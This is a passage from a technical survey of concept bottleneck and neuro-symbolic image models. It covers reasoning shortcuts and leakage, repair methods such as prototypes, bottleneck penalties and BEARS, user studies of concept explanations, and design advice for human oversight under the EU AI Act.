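Newer work gets more from each concept label. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use prototypes, which are reference points computed from a few labelled examples. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in space. The prototype of a concept is the average point of its labelled examples. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes:

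probability of concept *c* = exp(−*d*²(*c*)) / sum of exp(−*d*²) over all competing concepts.

Here *d*(*c*) is the distance from the image to the prototype of *c*. If "4" and "9" are the only options and their squared distances are 1 and 3, the probability of "4" is about 88%. Training rewards the network for classifying the labelled examples correctly and for satisfying the rules on all other images. The network is therefore less likely to classify an unlabelled 4 that looks like the labelled one as a 9.

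On the same kind of even-and-odd digit task, one labelled image per digit was enough:

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Pretraining on the labelled images and altered copies | 55 | 42 | 39 |
| Reconstruction, entropy and all labels for 4 and 9 | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Prototypes | 96 | 98 | 95 |

The pretrained models started from the same labelled images plus more than 150 altered copies, so the labels alone do not explain the gain. On a task with coloured shapes, however, pretraining reached a concept F1 of 90 to 91, close to the 90 to 94 reached with prototypes, so most of the gain there came from having labels at all.

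Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one example per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence of it. The proof assumes that images of the same concept form a separate cluster. Handwritten digits come close to this, but pedestrians in street scenes vary in size, position and background. On BDD-OIA, with 126 labelled images, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 only from 8 to 16, with a standard deviation of 15 across runs. Collapse improved more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35. These F1 scores are not comparable with the 2023 figures, which come from a different set-up.

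The method also depends on having a labelled example of each concept. In the task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no example, and to 42 when two had none. It was 25 without any repair.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) introduces Soft-PNet, a method that removes the need to design a separate training loss for each task. Soft-PNet first stores concept combinations that satisfy the rules, such as the nine pairs from (1, 9) to (9, 1) for two digits that add up to 10. It then scores the stored pairs by how close each digit image lies to the prototypes, and trains the network towards the pairs with the highest scores. It keeps several candidates and repeatedly tries alternatives, so a poor first guess does not determine the outcome.

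With one labelled example per digit, Soft-PNet identified 96% of the digits in the even-and-odd task, compared with 27% for a similar search without prototypes. On small Sudoku boards, the figures were 99% and 32%. The comparison favours Soft-PNet because the older search had no labelled examples. Galván-López and colleagues also report that Soft-PNet has similar or better concept accuracy than the prototype method of Andolfi and Giunchiglia, and takes up to 50% less training time per pass through the data. Their three tasks use digits and simple shapes, so the result does not show that the method can overcome the difficulty with street scenes.

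### Limiting what a score can carry

For leakage, the simplest repair is to pass only hard values to the task predictor, although errors in those values can still leak information. This repair also discards useful uncertainty and treats related concepts as separate decisions. Havasi and colleagues therefore proposed an autoregressive version, which predicts the concepts one at a time, using each value to predict the next. This version is slower because it can't predict all the concepts at once.

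Information-bottleneck training instead penalises unwanted information in the scores themselves. The version by Almudévar and colleagues minimises

label loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σⱼ KL(*p*(*z*ⱼ | *x*) ‖ *q*(*z*ⱼ | *c*ⱼ)).

Here *z*ⱼ is the score for concept *j*, *c*ⱼ is its true value and *x* is the image. KL measures how much the distribution of scores for this image differs from the distribution expected from the concept's true value alone. For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty is essentially the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, which is 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". All images with a pedestrian should therefore get the same "pedestrian" score, whatever else they show.

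The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. If two kinds of image have average scores that differ by 0.2, the best possible guess at an image's kind from one noisy score is right only about 54% of the time.

The penalty's weight, γ, determines how much label accuracy is lost. The table shows label accuracy for an ordinary CBM, an autoregressive CBM, and models trained with the penalty at two values of γ. MPI3D and Shapes3D are image datasets of simple objects. In both, the label was the object's shape, and the concepts were other properties that don't help much in predicting it.

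| Dataset | Ordinary CBM | Autoregressive | Low γ | High γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.9% | 24.2% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 100% | 29.7% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 73.8% | 68.9% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB birds | 77.6% | 75.5% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 91.1% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

A working repair should produce the large losses seen on the simple objects, because the named concepts contain little information about the answer. Concept accuracy hardly changed. On CUB, it was 96.3% for the ordinary CBM and 95.8% with high γ.

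The results at low γ warrant more caution. Almudévar and colleagues measured how much information the scores carried about properties missing from the concept list, such as floor colour. On Shapes3D, the scores removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about these properties in the ordinary CBM and only 2.5% at low γ. But label accuracy at low γ was still 100%, while models restricted to the concepts reached only about 30%, so the scores must have retained information about the shape itself. Developers who tune γ should also check whether accuracy exceeds what the true concepts alone allow.

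The penalty removed less on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where the corresponding figure fell only from 18.5% to 17.6% even at high γ. Interventions did improve, however. Correcting many concepts could increase the ordinary CBM's error, whereas models trained with low or medium γ responded best overall when only some concepts were corrected.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses a different penalty and reports that label accuracy usually rises. On CUB, one of its two versions raised the accuracy of a jointly trained soft CBM from 70.8% to 72.7% and that of an independently trained hard one from 64.4% to 68.9%. On Animals with Attributes 2, the changes were small and went in both directions. The penalty applies to all the information a score carries about the image, including information about the concept itself, while another term rewards information about the label. A score could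 therefore lose irrelevant detail and still leak the label, so the accuracy gains, though useful, are not evidence that leakage has gone.

If the concept set is incomplete, removing leakage removes information the model needs, so developers should first try to add the missing concepts. If that is impossible, they can keep the extra information in a residual channel and train the model with L_int and L_mono to handle full and partial corrections, or use MixCEM if they expect corrupted images.

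### Repairing a model that already exists

If a trained model has swapped two concepts, renaming them may be enough to repair it. Developers compare its outputs with a small labelled sample and swap the names "red light" and "pedestrian". If the task predictor uses given rules, they must then connect each rule to the renamed concept. Renaming cannot repair a model that has merged the two concepts, because its extractor gives the same output for pedestrians and red lights.

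Some concepts are correct but should not affect the answer, such as "beach" in a model that classifies birds. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, let an expert mark such concepts for removal. Removal alone can fail because other concepts still carry information about the background, or because the model relied on the background so heavily that it performs badly without it.

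CBDebug retrains the model in three steps. First, it uses the model's scores for the removed concepts to estimate which backgrounds appear in which images. Second, it gives more weight to images that break the usual pattern. Suppose 45% of the photographs show waterbirds on water, 5% waterbirds on land, 45% landbirds on land and 5% landbirds on water. If background and bird type were independent, each group would make up 25%. A waterbird on land therefore gets a weight of 25/5 = 5, and a waterbird on water gets 25/45, or about 0.56. Finally, CBDebug alters images that follow the usual pattern, for instance by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water.

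Enouen and Galhotra report that the method improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of images by up to 26% over the original model. The expert only has to judge a list of concepts, not thousands of photographs. But the method removes a concept for every class, even if it is misleading for only one. It also relies on the scores of the removed concepts, so if "beach" really responds to white feathers, the new weights will correct for the wrong thing.

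A small number of human labels can help models that got their concept labels from a vision-language model. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) use a Gaussian process to spread an expert's labels to other images. This statistical method gives similar predictions for similar inputs and becomes less certain far from labelled examples. Here, it measures similarity using the vision-language model's internal description of each image. The resulting concepts were more accurate than those based on the vision-language model alone, even when the expert labelled only 1% of the data.

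A random 1% of the images may contain hardly any examples of a rare concept, so it makes sense to focus the labels on the worst or most uncertain concepts. Debole and colleagues support this by using the model's uncertainty to guide the choice.

### When the meaning stays ambiguous

If no practical repair fixes a concept's meaning, the model can at least show that the meaning is uncertain. Rule-based predictors seldom do this by themselves and tend to be confident even about wrongly grounded concepts. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) address this with an ensemble, a group of concept extractors trained on the same task. Training rewards the extractors for predicting the labels correctly, for differing from one another and for spreading their concept predictions. BEARS then averages their outputs.

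Where the task fixes a concept's meaning, accurate extractors have to agree. Where it does not, they can disagree, and the average becomes uncertain. Consider four extractors that all receive an image of a lone pedestrian:

| Extractor | Red light | Pedestrian | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | stop |
| Swapped | 1 | 0 | stop |
| Merged into "red light" | 1 | 0 | stop |
| Merged into "pedestrian" | 0 | 1 | stop |
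| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | stop |

The decision to stop is certain, but each concept has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, so a user can trust the decision without trusting the displayed reason. On an empty road, all four extractors predict no hazard, so the entropy is zero.

This works only if the model averages complete predictions. If it treated the two averaged concepts as independent, it would assign 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% probability to an empty road and only 75% to "stop". The survey by Marconato and colleagues cites a proof that, for most rules, a single extractor that treats concepts as independent cannot represent this kind of uncertainty.

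According to the survey, BEARS needs only 5 to 10 extractors in practice, and it improved models' shortcut awareness more than other common ways of estimating uncertainty. However, it requires training and running every extractor. A later method, NeSyDM, trains a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step and can represent how they depend on each other. The survey reports that NeSyDM's confidence reflects its accuracy at least as well as BEARS's does.

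Developers can also use the uncertainty to choose which concepts to label. In the example, a developer would first label a lone pedestrian, because the extractors disagree most there. The labels "pedestrian, no red light" rule out the swapped extractor and the one that merged both hazards into "red light". The remaining two still disagree about a lone red light, so the developer would label that scene next, leaving only the correct extractor. If the developer instead chose randomly from the 1,000 driving frames used earlier, about 60% of the labels would go to empty roads, where the extractors already agree.

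A single merged extractor would not show which concepts to label, because it predicts wrong concepts with high confidence. Consistent with this, the survey reports that choosing which concepts to label by BEARS's uncertainty dealt with shortcuts using fewer labels than choosing by an ordinary predictor's uncertainty.

The extractors can agree and still be wrong, because ten of them cannot represent thousands of possible shortcuts and may all learn the same simple one. Estimating uncertainty also does not correct the wrong grounding, so users still cannot rely on the concept as an explanation or expect corrections to work.

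### From fault to first repair

| Fault found | First repair to try | Test of whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts swapped | Rename them and reconnect the rules | Check both concepts in scenes that contain only one of them |
| Several concepts merged | Label the concepts that matter most, or use prototypes if examples form clear clusters | Draw a new confusion matrix and apply the rules of the intended new use |
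| A concept responds to another object | Process the objects separately | Hide each object in turn and measure the change in the score |
| A combination missing from training | Collect and label examples of it | Measure concept recall on new examples of that combination |
| Poor labels from a vision-language model | Add a small set of human labels and spread them to similar images | Compare the concepts with separate human labels |
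| Leakage with a complete concept set | Use a more flexible task predictor if the rule needs one, then hard values or bottleneck training | Measure leakage again and enter the model's own displayed values, which should not change the answer |
| Leakage with an incomplete concept set | Add the missing concepts, or keep a residual channel and train with L_int and L_mono | Test partial and full corrections on each kind of scene |
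| An unwanted concept affects the answer | Remove it, reweight the data and retrain | Measure accuracy on the group that breaks the usual pattern |
| Ambiguity that no affordable repair removes | Use BEARS and label the most uncertain concepts | Check on labelled images that wrong concepts have high uncertainty |

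## What people do with concept explanations and interventions

Most intervention tests use simulated users. Real users may overlook a wrong concept, enter a false value or accept the model's answer. In the few experiments with real users, concepts sometimes improved people's decisions, but correcting the concepts often changed little.

### Emails and sparrows

In the largest experiments, Bogani and colleagues tested 705 people online. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items without feedback. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two.

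People received one of four kinds of help. Some had none, and some saw only the model's answer. Others also saw six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails or "striped chest" for birds, each marked as detected or not. The last group could switch these concepts on and off and see whether the answer changed. The table shows how often people classified the items correctly:

| Help | Emails | Birds |
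|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than none but did not differ significantly from each other. On birds, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no help, but neither was significantly better than the model's answer alone. The model by itself would have scored 80%.

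The cases where the model is wrong matter most to an overseer. On the emails the model got wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for people who also saw the concepts (p = 0.047). People with no help from the model did about as well as those who saw the concepts, so the concepts mainly kept people from being misled by a wrong answer. People who could edit the concepts did not do significantly better than those who saw only the answer.

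On birds, however, people who saw fixed concepts did no better than people who saw only the model's answer when the model was wrong. The reported averages imply that both groups were right only 50% to 55% of the time on these photographs, compared with roughly 70% for unaided people. The difference between fixed concepts and no help was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058), but it is consistent with people relying too much on the model. The overall gain came from the photographs that the model classified correctly, where accuracy rose from 74% without help to 90% with fixed concepts.

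Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use them. Their conclusion fits the overall averages, but the protection against wrong answers appeared in the familiar email task, where the concepts were more subjective. The two tasks differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

The comparison with unaided people is also less reliable for birds. The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited for the bird study, mostly for failing attention checks, and about two-thirds of those who failed were in the unaided group.

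### Which concepts people correct

In the bird task, people changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. In the email task, they changed 22% and 9%. They chose which values to change fairly well but left most of the errors in place. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. The rest corrected about half of the wrong bird concepts.

People classified 88% of the birds correctly when they had changed at least one concept, and 79% when they had changed none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

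The bird result may partly reflect who chose to intervene. When the researchers left out people who never edited a concept, accuracy in the editable group rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% with the model's answer alone. But this removes the people who were probably least engaged from only one of the two groups. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that it cannot explain the whole gain, because the same exclusion produced no comparable gain on emails.

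Among people in the editable group who intervened at least once, accuracy was higher on the photographs where they intervened. This comparison is more convincing because differences between people explain less of the result. But people chose when to intervene, and may have done so where the mistake was easiest to see. A stronger test would randomly choose the photographs on which each person can edit the concepts.

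Two of the six concepts in the bird study also had the wrong names by accident. The researchers trained one detector on labels for "brown crown" but presented it to users as "crested head", defined as a small tuft of feathers. They trained another on the colour of the nape but presented it as the colour of the eyebrow. A user could therefore enter the correct value for the displayed concept but change the score for a different one. The published results combine all six concepts, so they do not show how people dealt with these two.

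### Whether visible errors make people reject good answers

If a model gives the right answer but displays a wrong concept, people may reject both the answer and the explanation. Bogani and colleagues studied this with the bird photographs the model had classified correctly. They left out the emails because their two annotators agreed on only 74% of the email concepts, compared with 90% for birds.

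With fixed concepts, each additional concept error lowered the odds that a person would accept the correct answer by an estimated 28%. For example, if 90% of people would accept a correct answer with no concept errors, about 87% would accept it with one error. Errors had no such effect when people could edit the concepts.

The evidence for this is weak. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but neither group showed a significant trend by itself. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 0.72 was 0.32 to 1.59, so the true effect could be anything from a large loss of acceptance to a gain. No photograph had more than two concept errors, which also made an effect harder to detect.

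A questionnaire showed no significant difference in overall trust between the groups that received help. People who had edited concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the answer to agree that the system could outperform a novice. That statement was one of eight, and the comparison again left out people who never intervened. Lower trust may also have been justified, since the model was wrong about a fifth of the items.

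### Doctors and blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 people with expertise in dermatology and 104 lay people. The experts each diagnosed ten skin images as either melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's answer and its concepts, and could move a slider for each concept between 0 and 1. The model was right about seven of the ten images.

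The lay people played blackjack with advice from a model that identified concepts such as the total value of their cards. Furby and colleagues divided them into eight groups of 13, which differed in the model they used and the explanations they saw. The accurate model recommended the best move 98.9% of the time and had a concept accuracy of 99.8%. For the weaker model, the figures were 81.3% and 96.4%. The researchers had trained the weaker model on unusually designed aces and sevens, so it often misread ordinary ones. (The paper's discussion of agreement mistakenly gives the concept accuracies as the accuracies of the models' advice.)

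Showing players the concepts along with the model's advice seemed to help them choose the best move. With the accurate model, players chose it 91.0% of the time when they saw the concepts and 84.6% when they saw only the advice. With the weaker model, the rates were 81.4% and 78.1%. The overall difference was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), which tests only for an improvement, but it would not have been significant in a two-tailed test.

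Corrections were less successful. They often brought the concepts closer to the truth, but they improved the answers of only the weaker blackjack model. Only 14 of the experts' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis, and only 29 of the players' 243 altered its advice.

Furby and colleagues suggest that the models gave weight to different concepts than people did. Another possible reason is that many of the changes were experiments. Furby and colleagues classified 45 of the experts' changes and 160 of the players' as exploration, such as moving the same slider several times or leaving it near the middle. If an answer gets worse after an exploratory change, that is not evidence that a correction failed. The skin concepts may also have been insufficient for the diagnosis, as in Shin and colleagues' simulations on the same dataset.

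### Agreement and justified trust

Furby and colleagues measure trust by how often experts agreed with the model. When the experts left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model's diagnosis 82% of the time, which is above the model's accuracy of 70%. When they changed a concept, they had agreed with its initial diagnosis only 66% of the time. The researchers think interventions brought trust closer to the model's accuracy.

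But matching the two percentages does not make trust justified. Imagine three doctors who each agree with a model on seven out of ten images, when the model is right about seven:

| Doctor | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 70% | 100% |
| B | 5 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 70% | 60% |
| C | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 70% | 40% |

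Only doctor A's trust is justified. Evaluators should therefore measure separately how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The reported averages imply that the real experts accepted about 90% of the model's correct diagnoses and about half of its wrong ones. Their own accuracy was 78%, but no expert worked without the model, so the study cannot show whether the model helped them.

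Furby and colleagues also report that experts' agreement with the model rose from 66% to 78% after interventions. The higher figure counts agreement with any diagnosis the model gave before, during or after the changes. Only two diagnoses were possible, so if the model switched, it had given the expert's diagnosis at some point. Agreement with the model's final diagnosis was still 66%.

In the blackjack study, agreement with the final advice rose from 77% before the changes to 83% after them, but players who intervened did not choose significantly better moves than those who didn't. Furby and colleagues warn that interventions can lead to overtrust, especially among people who lack the expertise to judge the answer.

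### False explanations that look plausible

Neither team deliberately introduced a reasoning shortcut. The emails and bird photographs contained ordinary detection errors, some of them severe. The detector for "attachment interaction" found only 7% of the emails that asked the reader to open an attachment, although the model classified 92% of all emails correctly. The unusual playing cards created systematic concept errors, but they also made the advice worse, which gave players another reason to become suspicious.

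Furby and colleagues describe an experiment by Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou in which concepts occurred in different combinations after training. People chose which concepts to remove from the model, and their choices worked much better than random removal. This suggests that people can recognise a concept that should not affect the answer, but it does not show that they would notice if a concept labelled "red light" responded to pedestrians.

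We can therefore only infer what people would do with such a model. If they leave most visible errors uncorrected even when asked to check the concepts, they will probably miss many false explanations of correct answers, which give them less reason to check. Some false explanations also contain no visible error, such as when the model correctly reports "striped wings" but gets that value from the bird's head. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs that clearly showed every relevant part of the bird, so the correction rate may be lower than their 33% in harder cases.

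A direct test would use two models, one with correct concepts and one with a planted shortcut, that give the same answers to every question in the first part of the experiment. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of the models and record which errors the participant noticed and corrected. They would then give participants cases where the two models' answers differ, to find out whether the false explanations had led them to trust the wrong model.

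### Uncertain and mistaken corrections

People who do intervene can be wrong or unsure. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), Collins, Raman and colleagues asked 89 people to describe two birds each. Participants selected the plausible options for 28 features, such as wing colour, and gave each option a probability.

Most people gave reasonable probabilities, but some were far off. On average, they rated unlikely options too low and likely ones too high, often rounding to 0% or 100%. Some of this apparent error comes from comparing their answers with species-wide labels, but the researchers also found real mistakes when they checked the answers by hand.

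Collins and colleagues then entered these judgements into concept models. Some judgements corrected a wrong classification, and others made a correct one wrong, even when the software chose the concepts using advance knowledge of which should help most.

Recording a person's doubt is also difficult. The annotators of the original bird dataset could say they were "guessing", "probably" right or "definitely" right. When Collins and colleagues tried different probabilities for "probably", the model's accuracy sometimes changed greatly. Someone unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed may still be certain that it is not round, and spreading the doubt over every shape made interventions less useful. Training on uncertain concept values made models more robust to uncertain corrections, but too much uncertainty in training did harm.

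Software can also learn when to ask for help. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to choose between predicting a value itself and asking a person. Ideally, it asks when

probability that the person is wrong + cost of asking < probability that the model is wrong.

Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being wrong and the penalty for consulting a person is 0.05. Consulting a person with a 10% chance of being wrong is worthwhile, because 0.10 + 0.05 is less than 0.20. Consulting one with an 18% chance is not, because 0.18 + 0.05 is more than 0.20.

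Pugnana and colleagues tested this on bird images, using simulated human answers based on the annotators' recorded uncertainty. A model that could ask about concepts did no better than one that could ask only for the final classification. On a set of small photographs, where the simulated people always knew the right concepts and there was no penalty for asking, accuracy was 98.4% when the model could ask about both concepts and final answers, compared with 91.9% when it could ask only for final answers. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that how much concept questions help depends heavily on how well people can answer them.

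### How many concepts people can check

A longer list of concepts can describe an image more completely, but it also gives people more to check. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues recruited 125 people online. Most of them looked at ten photographs and marked which concepts from a list were present. The researchers then used these marks to calculate which of four types of scene the explanation would predict:

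| Concepts listed | Present concepts found | Median time per photograph | Scene matched the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

The researchers selected only photographs for which the explanation matched the model's answer when the true concepts were used. People's mistakes in marking concepts therefore changed the result for more than a third of the photographs.

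82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. The bird models in earlier sections use 112 concepts. Checking all 112 at the pace of the 32-concept group would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph.

Removing concepts from the model would shorten the list, but it could leave the concept set incomplete and make leakage more likely. It is safer to keep the concepts the model needs and display only those that matter most for each case.

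### The duty of human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must also be able to disregard or override the output.

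This duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, changed the timetable. According to the law firm summary *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028.

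Displaying a model's concepts could help an overseer interpret its output, but only if the concepts match their names. A false explanation could mislead the overseer, and the bird study suggests that even ordinary concept displays may not prevent automation bias. Article 14 does not mention concept models or set a minimum accuracy for explanations.

Overseers who disagree with a diagnosis also need a way to reject it directly, because editing the concepts may not change it. In the skin study, most of the experts' edits left the diagnosis unchanged. The online guide *EU AI Act human oversight* recommends an override that overseers can easily reach and that the system records. It also recommends testing explanation tools with the people who will do the overseeing.

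### What to show an overseer

The evidence is too limited to determine the best design, but it supports some practical choices:

- **Show how reliable each concept is.** Overseers need to know how often the model misses a concept and how often it reports one falsely, in cases like the one in front of them. In the email study, a grey "attachment interaction" box was almost no evidence that an email lacked such a request. A concept this poor should carry a prominent warning or disappear from the display.
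- **Show a short list and what it leaves out.** Around eight concepts is a reasonable starting point. If hidden concepts or unnamed information also affected the answer, the display should make this clear, so that overseers do not take the list for the whole explanation.
- **Let overseers express partial doubt.** Besides choosing "cannot tell", they should be able to rule out some options for a concept and remain unsure about the rest.
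- **Keep the original answer visible after a correction.** If the answer changes, the overseer should check related concepts before accepting the new one, because correcting only some concepts can make a right answer wrong.
- **Separate corrections from the final decision.** A button for rejecting the answer should work whatever the concepts show.

For high-stakes decisions, developers could also ask overseers for their own judgement before showing them the model's answer. The experiments above did not test this, but it would show how often the model's answer leads people to abandon a correct decision.

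Before deployment, developers should test the display with the intended overseers, using cases where the answer is wrong and others where it is right but the explanation is false. For the driving model, these would include a lone pedestrian whom the display reports as a red light. Developers should record whether overseers notice the false concept, which values they change, and whether they still stop the car.
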